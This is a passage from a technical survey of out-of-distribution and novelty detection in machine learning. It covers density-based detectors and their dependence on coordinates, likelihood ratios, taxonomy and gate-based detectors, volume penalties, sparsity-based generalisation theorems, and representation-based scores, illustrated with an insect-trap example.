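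In the calculation for the unit square, an error in $\tau$ affects only the detection rate. The limit on false alarms depends only on the 225 cells and the ordinary insects, so it holds even if the supports are not really 0.1 apart. If an unlisted moth lies 0.05 from a listed one, the detector accepts it, and the false-alarm rate measured on held-out photographs is as low as before.

Garov and Chaudhuri reply that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have the properties that the theorems assume. They cite benchmarks in which the unknown images differ from the known ones in subject or style. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable when the images differ clearly in both subject and style, and they leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

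This is a fair explanation of why detectors do well on such benchmarks, but it gives little support to a claim about the next unknown class. People choose a benchmark's unknown images, often from a different dataset, and that choice may have created the separation. The insect data are evidence against separation for the species a biologist wants to find. Softmax confidence did worst on moths from the same region, and the DNA barcodes of some confused species were about 98% identical. A designer can get partial evidence by hiding one listed species at a time and measuring how far it lies from the rest. If the hidden species are often closer than $\tau$, the assumption is probably wrong. If they never are, the assumption is more plausible for species of the same sort, though some species may remain undescribed because they resemble known ones.

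Garov and Chaudhuri say that their results fall short of explaining the practical success of detectors across applications. They suggest that one cause is that the theorems concern the worst admissible domain, whereas the unknown classes in a benchmark are not chosen to make detection fail. They propose studying the average risk instead, which requires assuming a distribution over unknown classes. This assumption is more flexible than a fixed distance. The Dirichlet process models make an assumption of this kind when they place new species according to the spread of the known ones.

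## Can the designer fix the grouping by hand?

A separation distance, a smooth density and a convex region are hard for a biologist to defend, and a good set of cells takes work to design. A method Bishop proposed for novelty detection in 1994 seems to need none of them. The designer fits a probability density to the training data and flags every input whose density falls below a threshold. The density is high where examples crowd together and low where they are sparse, so this looks like a direct test of whether an input is unusual.

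### Density depends on the units

Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when the units do. Suppose a biologist measures wing lengths and finds that the density of listed moths is 0.05 per millimetre at 10 mm and 0.10 at 40 mm, so a 10 mm moth is more unusual than a 40 mm one. A colleague records the square of the length instead, because it is closer to the wing's area. An extra millimetre adds about 20 to the square near 10 mm and about 80 near 40 mm. The colleague's densities are therefore 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and 0.10/80 = 0.00125, which makes the 40 mm moth more unusual, though neither biologist has made a mistake.

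Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument on this effect. If $f$ is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, the density in the new coordinates is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

With several measurements, the factor by which $f$ stretches volume near $x$, called the Jacobian determinant, replaces the slope $f'(x)$.

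Take a measurement that follows the standard normal distribution. Its density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.00013 at 4, so a detector would flag 4 long before 0. Now let $f$ be the cumulative distribution function, which turns each value into the probability of drawing a smaller one. It maps 0 to 0.5 and 4 to 0.99997, and its slope at any point is the density there. The formula then divides each density by itself:

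$$\frac{0.399}{0.399} = 1, \qquad \frac{0.00013}{0.00013} = 1.$$

Every value has density 1 in the new coordinates, so density gives no basis for flagging 4 rather than 0. The change is reversible, so it loses no information.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any density that is positive throughout a convex region, a change of coordinates can make the density uniform or give each point almost any density the designer chooses. If each input has two or more measurements, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Forcing the data into a standard shape such as a bell curve therefore doesn't determine which inputs are outliers.

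The pixel values in a moth photo depend on how engineers tuned the sensor and resized the image, even if nobody made those choices to fool a detector. Le Lan and Dinh give an example with ordinary pixel colours. In an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Most viewers would call the white pixels the odd ones. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colours as the white ones, so black and white have the same density. Only the dark grey has a lower density, so a detector with a perfect density model flags the dark grey pixels instead of the white ones.

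The probability of a cell doesn't depend on the coordinates. The interval from 3.5 to 4.5 has a probability of 0.02% under the normal distribution, and so does the matching interval in the new coordinates. But the coordinates influence which cells seem natural. Intervals of equal width have the same probability on the new scale but very different probabilities on the old one. Le Lan and Dinh remark that methods based on probability masses rely on a deliberate partition of the inputs, which makes the designer's prior knowledge explicit. A density detector also relies on a partition, into small cells of equal volume, but the designer usually gets it from the file format rather than choosing it.

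The argument assumes that ordinary inputs have a positive density everywhere. If listed and unlisted insects never produced the same photograph, a photograph of an unlisted insect would have zero true density in any coordinates. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assume this when they attribute the failures of density detectors to errors in the fitted models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any Gaussian noise would make the distributions overlap. The disagreement matters less in practice because fitted models spread some probability over the whole input space, so a real detector compares small densities, whose order depends on the coordinates.

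### Higher density for unfamiliar images

The problem first became widely known through a surprising result in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a network that computes an exact density for each image, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They reported densities in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images needed 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, and the typical house number had a density around $2^{3300}$ times as high as the typical CIFAR-10 image. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing.

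Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and stopping the training early didn't prevent it. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 images and sit close to the middle of the CIFAR-10 range.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that makes this precise. For a perfect model $p$ of the ordinary distribution $P$, and an unfamiliar distribution $Q$, it reduces to

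$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and is never negative. The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose $P$ is the standard normal distribution, and $Q$ has the same mean but a tenth of the standard deviation. The divergence is 1.81 and the entropy difference $H(Q) - H(P)$ is −2.30, so their sum is about −0.5, which means unfamiliar inputs have the higher average log-density. The entropy difference reverses the ranking, and unlike the divergence, it depends on the choice of coordinates.

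### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

The *typicality test*, one of many proposed repairs, comes from a later paper by Nalisnick and others. It flags an input if its log-density is far from the average, whether too high or too low. To see why a high density can be suspicious, suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers. The density is highest when all of them are zero, but random draws lie about 31.6 from that point and almost never closer than 29. An input of all zeros would therefore be very strange, despite having the highest density.

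A test for unusual log-densities assumes that unfamiliar inputs have them, so it misses a photograph of an unlisted moth whose log-density is average. The test also depends on the coordinates. Transforming the inputs with their cumulative distribution function makes every density equal to 1, so every log-density is zero and the test never flags anything.

A *likelihood ratio* does survive a change of coordinates. It divides the density under the training distribution by the density under a second, *background* distribution, and flags inputs with a low ratio. Both densities change by the same factor, which cancels. For the normal example, with a background spread evenly from −5 to 5:

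| Score | At 0 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Density, original coordinates | 0.399 | 0.00013 |
| Density, after the mapping | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio, in either coordinates | 3.99 | 0.0013 |

The designer has to supply the background distribution, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess at how anomalies are distributed. Bishop had already interpreted his density threshold as a threshold on the ratio to a uniform background. Later choices include the training data with noise added, a model of a broader collection of images, and a general-purpose compressor such as PNG. The compressor corrects for the high densities that simple images receive. Each background suits different unknown classes, and a background that is uniform in one set of coordinates is not uniform in another.

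*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* rejects the approach altogether. It reports that deliberately worsening a density model, by simplifying the shape of its bell curves, steadily improved detection. In *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained Glow-type models did as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. If detection improves as the fit gets worse, a better density model can't be the remedy. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) attributes the problem to reducing each model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the responses from every part of the model, but it works on batches rather than single inputs.

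Other researchers attribute density's failures to computing it on pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that even a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. They then trained diffusion models on the lists of numbers that existing image networks compute. With ImageNet as the ordinary data and four sets of unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 93.2% for one network, 87.2% for another and 63.8% for a third. A simple distance to the nearest training examples scored 93.1%, 87.3% and 66.6% on the same three. The choice of network changed the diffusion models' average by up to 29 points, while the two methods differed by less than 3 points on any one network.

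Kim and Yoon's own repair supports the same conclusion. They add noise to each image before computing its density, and add more noise the less the image resembles stored training examples, as measured by a separate pre-trained network. This ordered the densities correctly on ten pairs of datasets. But the ordering was about as good when they gave the density model only the noise. The amount of noise was then the only information about the image's content, so the detection came from the resemblance measure.

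### A taxonomy with an "others" option

A designer who has to choose a grouping anyway can do so explicitly. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) wanted a detector that copes with many classes, so they used the taxonomy that comes with ImageNet to divide its 1,000 classes into eight groups, including animals, plants, fungi and artifacts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, softmax confidence caught about 83% of unfamiliar images when there were 50 classes, but 23% when there were 1,000.

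Each group has its own softmax and an extra option called "others". A training photograph of a daisy counts as a daisy in the plant group and as "others" in the remaining seven. The network therefore gets plenty of examples of "others" without any outside data. The detector's score is the lowest "others" probability over the groups:

$$s(x) = \min_{k}\; p^{k}_{\text{others}}(x).$$

A familiar image belongs to some group, so its lowest "others" probability should be small. An image that fits no group should get a high probability of "others" in all of them. If the insect classifier had three groups, the results might look like this:

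| Photograph | "Others" among moths | "Others" among beetles | "Others" among flies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed moth | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Spider | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Unlisted moth | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Huang and Li's detector caught 60% of unfamiliar images on average over four datasets. The best earlier method they tested caught 46%, and softmax confidence caught 23%. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. The detector did best on photographs of unlisted plants, catching 91%. It did worst on close-ups of textures, where it caught 40% and the best earlier method caught 50%.

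Some of the gain doesn't come from the taxonomy. Grouping the classes by automatic clustering still lets through 18 percentage points fewer unfamiliar images than softmax confidence does. Even random groups beat softmax confidence on three of the four datasets, though with about one point less accuracy on known classes. The "others" option seems to help whether or not the groups are meaningful.

The moth group's "others" examples are all beetles and flies, so nothing teaches the network to put an unfamiliar moth, like the unlisted one in the table, in "others". *Learning and the Unknown* argues more generally that a background class isn't sufficient for handling unknown inputs. Huang and Li's result for plants shows that a new class can sometimes be detected even when it shares a group with known ones. But Mohammad and Younis found that classifiers usually gave an unlabelled type of car or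 bird the name of a related type, and the moth trap is closer to their case.

### A chain of yes-or-no questions

A taxonomy can also go from general to specific. MonuMAI, a phone app from Granada, classifies the architectural style of a monument as Hispano-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque. Users also send it photos of sculptures, office blocks and scenes with no clear subject. In *SeNeDiF-OOD*, Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) put four detectors, or gates, in front of the classifier, each applying a narrower test than the one before. The app classifies an image only if it passes all four.

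| Gate | Data behind it | Share it passed of the images it should pass | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a photograph of the real world? | ImageNet, against handwritten digits and textures | 98% | 96.0% |
| Is it a building? | 50,000 buildings and 50,000 other images | 98% | 97.7% |
| Is it a monument? | Monuments and ordinary buildings from Wikimedia Commons | 93% | 95.0% |
| Is it in one of the four styles? | The app's own training images, against monuments in other styles | 81% | 96.6% |

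The gates define five nested cells, and only the innermost is acceptable. Each rejected image comes with a reason, which is useful because the right response depends on it. A picture of a cat needs only an error message, while a monument in an unlisted style could go to an art historian, and its style could eventually become a fifth class.

The test set had 1,038 monuments in the four styles and 5,316 other images. The chain caught about 98% of the other images, compared with about 75% for the app's earlier filter. But it also wrongly rejected 24% of the monuments, while the earlier filter rejected 10%. Errors add up because a Gothic church has to pass every gate, and the last gate rejected nearly a fifth of the monuments it should have passed. Its threshold was the 95th percentile of scores on known styles, so it should have rejected only about 5% if the test photographs had resembled those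 used to set it.

The earlier filter was a weak baseline because it rejected an image only when the app found no architectural element, such as an arch, and the app could find arches in unrelated patterns. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues don't compare their chain with a single modern detector, so the results don't show that four gates are better than one. The first gate's test was also easy, because the unfamiliar images included digits and textures, the same kinds of images the designers had used to set it up. The researchers acknowledge that every gate needs carefully curated data and that the thresholds need periodic recalibration.

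### Charging for claimed volume

Instead of naming the groups, a designer can penalize a classifier for the amount of space it assigns to known classes. Alex Turner described this idea in *Open-Category Classification* (2018), a post on an AI safety forum. It opens with a passage from *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard and Where to Start*, in which someone shows a learner five burritos. The learner should find a rule that covers as little as possible beyond those five but still allows a new burrito that isn't an exact copy.

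Let $V$ be the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known class instead of labelling "unknown". Training then minimises

$$L + \lambda_1 R + \lambda_2 \hat{V},$$

where $L$ is the error on the training examples, $R$ penalises complicated rules, and $\hat{V}$ is $V$ rescaled so that it isn't negligible. Without $R$, the cheapest solution would be tiny islands around the training examples. Without $\hat{V}$, "dog" and "cat" could each take half of the space. The terms have to be added, as Turner notes in a comment under *Open-Category Classification*. If the volume multiplied the error, a classifier that called everything unknown would have a volume of zero and so a perfect score.

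Using a volume penalty amounts to assuming that unknown inputs are spread over the space, because the fraction of the space accepted as known equals the fraction of unknown inputs that would be wrongly accepted if they were spread evenly. Fang and colleagues' smallest-volume detector relies on the same assumption.

A volume penalty also relies on density, because the smallest region that contains 95% of ordinary inputs is the one where the density exceeds some threshold. For the standard normal distribution, this region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. After the inputs are mapped through the cumulative distribution function, every region that contains 95% of them has a length of exactly 0.95, so the penalty is the same for all of these regions. Le Lan and Dinh's argument therefore applies to volume penalties as much as to density thresholds.

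Even in fixed coordinates, someone has to measure $V$. This is easy for a decision tree. If a tree tests one grey pixel with 256 possible values and labels everything above 127 "unknown", the known class covers 128/256, or half. Larger trees need only a sum over their branches. A neural network has no branches to sum over, and there are about $10^{473{,}479}$ colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, too many to check one by one. Random sampling doesn't help much, because random pixels practically never form a cat, so the sample contains no information about the boundary around cats.

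Turner's preferred solution is to compress each image into a short list of numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from such a list. The classifier works on the compressed version, where the volume is smaller and easier to probe. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Of 10,000 random points in a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 1, the one nearest the centre is typically 0.99 away from it. A program could therefore find the surface of each known class from outside and ignore the interior.

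The number of probes still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten points along each axis, three dimensions need a grid of 100 probes for each direction of approach, and twenty dimensions need $10^{19}$. The method also assumes that the classes are roughly ball-shaped. More fundamentally, it works only if the autoencoder keeps unknown inputs apart from known ones. If all the training moths have plain antennae, encoding antennae does little to help the autoencoder reconstruct its inputs, so an unlisted moth with feathery ones may end up in the middle of a known class. Turner recommended trying the idea on very small input spaces first, and the post reports no experiments.

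### Distinguished features

Le Lan and Dinh's argument treats all coordinates as equally good. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from the opposite premise, that a learner perceives the world through distinguished features such as sights and sounds. Their paper addresses why systems often perform well on inputs unlike their training data, a problem Aaronson listed as open in his 2025 talk.

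Aaronson and colleagues begin with a puzzle that Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call something *grue* if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally. "Green" seems simpler to us, but people who had grown up with "grue" as a basic word would find "green" more complicated. Aaronson and colleagues describe each stone by two features, the time and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The green rule uses only the kind of stone, while the grue rule uses both features. They call rules that use few features *sparse*, and a preference for sparse rules therefore selects green.

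Their main theorem concerns inputs with $n$ features and a true rule $f$ that depends on at most $k$ of them. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the allowed rules on $k$ features, and let the number of training examples be at least

$$m = C\,\frac{d + k \log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

for a certain constant $C$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every allowed rule $h$ that uses at most $k$ features and fits all the examples has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the training distribution. It also has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every test distribution that agrees with the training distribution on the features that $f$ or $h$ uses. There are at most $2k$ of these, and the test distribution may differ arbitrarily on all the others.

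The proof is short. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and in use, $h$ and $f$ disagree equally often in both. The term $k \log n$ comes from not knowing in advance which features matter. It grows slowly with the number of features, and going from a thousand to a million only doubles it.

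The agreement has to include the features that $h$ uses. Suppose the right answer is feature 1, and feature 2 is always 0 in training. A rule that outputs feature 1 when feature 2 is 0, and the opposite of feature 1 when feature 2 is 1, fits all the training examples. If feature 2 is always 1 when the rule is used, the rule is always wrong.

A second version of the theorem relaxes the requirement of exact agreement. Every event with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ in use must have had at least $r$ times that probability in training, again judged only on the relevant features. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to $1/r$. A further version replaces single features with a few weighted combinations of them, so rotating the axes makes no difference. This protects the result against some changes of coordinates, but not against the arbitrary ones that Le Lan and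 Dinh consider.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrated the idea with census data. They trained models on four fifths of the records of 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested them on the remaining fifth and on 58,797 Texans. As the models used more of the 711 available columns, accuracy on the held-out Californians rose and then stayed at about 87.6%. Accuracy on Texans peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. The models that used more columns relied on columns whose values differed more between the states. The researchers compared the columns one at a time, but the theorem requires agreement on their joint distribution, so they present the result as an association and not a test of the theorem.

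The theorem gives conditions under which a classifier generalises to shifted inputs. It doesn't cover when to flag an input, but it does suggest which shifts a detector may ignore. If the insect classifier uses only wing pattern and body shape, and these determine the listed species, a new background can't change any of its answers. A detector that groups photographs by those two features alone will raise no alarms about backgrounds. The designer can examine the classifier to see which features it uses, and can check without labels whether their values have changed. Finding out which features the true rule uses is harder, because the designer doesn't know that rule.

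A new class breaks the reasoning because the old rule mislabels it. Suppose wing pattern is enough to tell the ten listed species apart, so antennae are irrelevant to naming them, but an eleventh species differs from one of the ten only in having feathery antennae. Wing patterns are distributed as before, so the condition holds and the classifier still agrees with the old rule, which gives the eleventh species a listed name. A version of the theorem for imperfect rules allows for this with an extra term, the lowest combined training and test error that any single allowed rule achieves. If no rule that fits the listed species also names the new one correctly, that term is at least as large as the new species' share of the catch.

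### Novelty in a dimension left out

Any grouping made in advance will miss an unlisted species that shares its cells with a listed one, as with the antennae. A photograph of a detailed scale model of a Gothic cathedral would probably pass all four of MonuMAI's gates, since none of them tests for size.

The designer can include more features, but each one multiplies the number of cells. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 cells, and the missing-mass bound then requires about 37,700 photographs to keep the expected false-alarm rate at or below 1%. Twenty features make about a million cells and require 38.6 million photographs. Real insects fill only some of the cells, so fewer photographs may be enough, but the designer can't know how many fewer before collecting them. A rule that requires unknown inputs to lie a distance $\tau$ away has the same problem, because somebody must decide which measurements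 count towards the distance.

Checking each feature separately keeps the number of cells from multiplying. Twenty yes-or-no features then need only forty cells, two for each feature, and a few thousand photographs are enough. But this grouping ignores combinations of features. If some listed moths have feathery antennae and others have spotted wings, an unlisted moth that has both still passes every check.

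## Can the grouping be learned from data?

A designer who doesn't know in advance which features will distinguish a new species can train a neural network and use the features it learns. Garov and Chaudhuri hoped that such features would separate different kinds of input. A network can learn to separate the species in its training data, but it is much less certain that it will also separate a species it was never trained on from the others.

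### A network as a coarsening

A neural network computes its answer in stages, or layers. ResNet-50, a common image network, turns the 150,528 colour values of a small photograph into 2,048 numbers in its next-to-last layer. This list is the photograph's *representation*, $e(x)$. The last layer computes one logit per species from it, as a weighted sum:

$$z_c(x) = w_c \cdot e(x) + b_c.$$

The weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ stay fixed after training, so two photographs with the same representation get the same logits and the same species name, however different their pixels are. The representation is therefore a coarsening that nobody designed. Two photographs almost never share all 2,048 numbers, so detectors treat them as alike when their representations are close, with the threshold setting how close they must be.

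The logits group photographs even more coarsely. A classifier for ten species outputs only ten logits, and two photographs with very different representations can have the same logits. A detector that uses only the logits can't tell those photographs apart.

### Four ways to score an input

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score, 1 minus the highest softmax probability, loses even more, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose one photograph has a logit of 5 for its best species and 1 for the other nine, while another has 2 and −2. Both get a confidence of 86%, although the second matches every species less well. The *energy* score keeps that difference:

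$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_c e^{z_c(x)/T}.$$

With the constant $T$ set to 1, the two photographs have energies of −5.15 and −2.15, so the second is ranked as stranger because its energy is higher. Their largest logits, 5 and 2, give the same ranking.

The extra information doesn't always help. For Swin-B, an image transformer, *DAVIS* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 62.5% with energy and 81.8% with softmax confidence across five sets of unfamiliar images.

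The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the representation itself. It measures how far a photograph lies from the mean $\mu_c$ of each known class, in units that reflect how much the class varies in that direction. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes this variation, and the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$s(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

Suppose that a representation has only two numbers, that listed hawk moths centre on (0, 0) and listed tiger moths on (12, 0), and that both clouds have the covariance matrix

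$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 4s mean that the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so each cloud is long and thin, with a standard deviation of 3 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it. For a photograph at (2, −2), the squared distance to the hawk moths is

$$\frac{5 \cdot 2^2 - 8 \cdot 2 \cdot (-2) + 5 \cdot (-2)^2}{9} = \frac{72}{9} = 8.$$

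The table adds two more photographs. Its last column gives the softmax confidence of an ideal classifier for these clouds, assuming the two species are equally common.

| Representation | Ordinary distance to hawk-moth mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 2 | over 99.99% |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | 8 | over 99.99% |
| (6, 0) | 6.0 | 20 | 50% |

If the clouds are bell-shaped, a share $e^{-s/2}$ of hawk moths lie further out than a photograph with score $s$. That is 37% for the first photograph and 1.8% for the second. A threshold of 5.99, which 5% of hawk moths exceed, accepts the first and flags the other two. Ordinary distance ignores the shape of the cloud, so it would rank the second photograph as more familiar than the first. Softmax confidence is low only for the third, which lies halfway between the species. It is high for the second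 because it is far from the border with the tiger moths.

The *nearest-neighbour distance* makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It is the distance from the photograph's representation to that of the $k$-th closest training example, $x_{(k)}$:

$$s(x) = \lVert e(x) - e(x_{(k)}) \rVert.$$

The detector flags a photograph when fewer than $k$ training examples lie within a threshold distance $\tau$ of it. For $k = 1$, this is the detector for separated supports, applied to representations instead of raw measurements. With a larger $k$, the detector doesn't accept a photograph just because it lies near one odd training example.

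Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared several scores on a classifier trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. The unfamiliar images showed clothing, Japanese characters, letters in odd fonts and characters from 50 alphabets. The average AUROC was 76% for the largest logit, 79% for softmax entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) and 92% for the nearest-neighbour distance computed on the logits.

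### What training throws away

All four scores fail if the representation maps an unknown class to the same region as a known one, and ordinary training does little to prevent this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a small network that learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. This task doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and when dogs were the unknown class, their representations overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

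Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this for an idealised model of training. They divide the content of an image into class features $x_y$, which separate the known classes, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the kind of image, such as an X-ray or a satellite picture. They assume that the two are independent and that all training images come from one domain. Training then minimises

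$$L = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y),$$

where $z$ is the representation and $y$ the label. The *mutual information* $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$, and it is zero when the two are independent. The first term penalises everything the representation retains about the image. The second rewards what it reveals about the label, with a weight $\beta$.

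If the representation contains one bit of information about the domain features, that bit adds 1 to the first term and nothing to the second, because the domain features don't help to predict any training label. Removing the bit therefore lowers $L$ by 1. The best representation that still predicts the labels has $I(x_d; z) = 0$, so it contains no information about whether an image is an X-ray. The paper's example is a classifier that calls Barney, a purple cartoon character, a dinosaur, because colour didn't help to tell the training dinosaurs apart.

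Ordinary training has no explicit penalty on retained information, so the theorem matters only as far as real networks compress as if they had one. The experiments test this indirectly. Yang, Kar and colleagues collected 11 datasets that each cover one domain, including butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images and yoga poses. They trained networks on two thirds of the classes in each. The remaining third served as unknown classes from the same domain, and digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and other images as unknown inputs from elsewhere. They repeated this with five random choices of classes. The average AUROCs for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, leaving out an unusual dataset of rocks, were:

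| Score | New class, same domain | Image from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.4% | 94.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2 | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 99.2% |

DINOv2 is a network that Meta trained on 142 million varied images without labels. Before fine-tuning, it separated inputs from other domains almost perfectly, with a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 99.6%, but did poorly on new classes within a domain, at 65.1%. After the researchers fine-tuned it on the labelled images of each dataset, the AUROC rose to 75.8% for new classes and fell to 91.0% for other domains. This comparison is the most direct evidence that training on one domain removes information about domains.

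It is less clear how much domain information training removes. For a network trained on colon tissue, softmax confidence had an average false positive rate of 53.0% across eight sets of images, at a 95% true positive rate. A perfect detector would score 0% and random guessing 95%. The abstract gives 53.0% as the figure for handwritten digits, but the figure for digits alone is 38.2%. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 12.5% on the same network, so much of the domain information had survived training and the softmax score didn't use it. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can show only that a representation contains at least a certain amount of information, not that the rest is gone.

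The remedy in the last row of the table uses both networks. A filter measures an image's distance to the 50th nearest training image in DINOv2's representation and rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images meet. Images that pass go to a second detector, which uses the network trained on the known classes. The filter rejects roughly 1% of ordinary images regardless of the second detector. Outliers in the training data can also set the threshold too high. The rock dataset, which included a marble countertop, had a threshold almost four times that for colon tissue. Setting the threshold so that only 98% of the rock training images passed reduced the false positive rate for other domains from 52.5% to 27.9%.

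At the insect trap, the filter would reject images of foxes and thumbs. It would not help detect an unlisted moth, because the moth belongs to the same domain as the listed ones. In the table, the filter leaves the AUROC for new classes practically unchanged.

### Does the choice of score, training or layer matter?

If the representation matters this much, no score should be best for every network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained with three methods on four datasets of small images. They sorted the unfamiliar image sets into near, middle and far by distance from the training data in CLIP's representation.

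On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, energy and the largest logit did best on near sets. Scores that use class means or the borders between classes became more competitive on more distant sets. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, the best scores for unfamiliar images mostly measured what was left of the representation after accounting for the main directions in which the training data vary. Scores based on softmax probabilities did best at the separate task of finding known images that the classifier had mislabelled.

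Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to *neural collapse*, the tendency of a well-trained network to contract each class tightly around its mean. They trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to recommend a shortlist of scores from eight measurements of this contraction, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The recommendations didn't require any unfamiliar images. The gap between the best score on each shortlist and the best of all 22 scores was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed score.

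But each shortlist had about eight scores, and the comparison used only the best of them, which a designer can't identify without unfamiliar images. Random shortlists of the same length are a fairer baseline. Compared with those, the recommended shortlists reduced the shortfall by about 36% on near and middle sets and 65% on far sets. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, they did about as well as random ones.

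Training methods affect detection even when the architecture stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise a study in which Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained with a different recipe. No detector was best for all of them. Average AUROC rose with accuracy on the known classes, but fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images.

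Earlier layers might still contain information that the last ones have discarded. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven kinds of image network by treating the output of each layer as if it were the final one. The last layer was usually the best single choice, but averaging the confidence over three to six layers helped CLIP. For one mid-sized CLIP model with ImageNet as the known data, average AUROC rose from 90.8% to 93.5%, and the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5% rose from 58% to 69%. On two harder sets, average AUROC rose from 68.1% to 75.7%. The method picks the combination of layers whose scores on ordinary images are most concentrated, so it doesn't need unfamiliar images.

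A larger CLIP model improved only from 91.66% to 91.70%, and transformers trained on class labels barely changed. The earlier layers of those transformers may still hold useful information that the test misses. It passes each layer's output through a final stage trained only for the last layer, which may be unable to use what the earlier layers contain.

### Representations learned without labels

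Training a network without labels is one way to keep it from discarding everything that doesn't help predict them. Self-supervised methods derive a training task from the images themselves. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one photograph and different representations to different photographs. This kind of task may preserve domain features, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve the features that define the classes.

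Yang, Yu and Desell, who also co-wrote *Domain Feature Collapse*, had already proved the corresponding result in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2025). They suppose that an image consists of two independent parts, that the invented task depends only on the first, and that the labels depend only on the second. Under the same idealised compression, the representation then contains no information about the labels, a failure they call *label blindness*. Choosing the training images by label doesn't help, because a selection based on the second part carries no information about the first.

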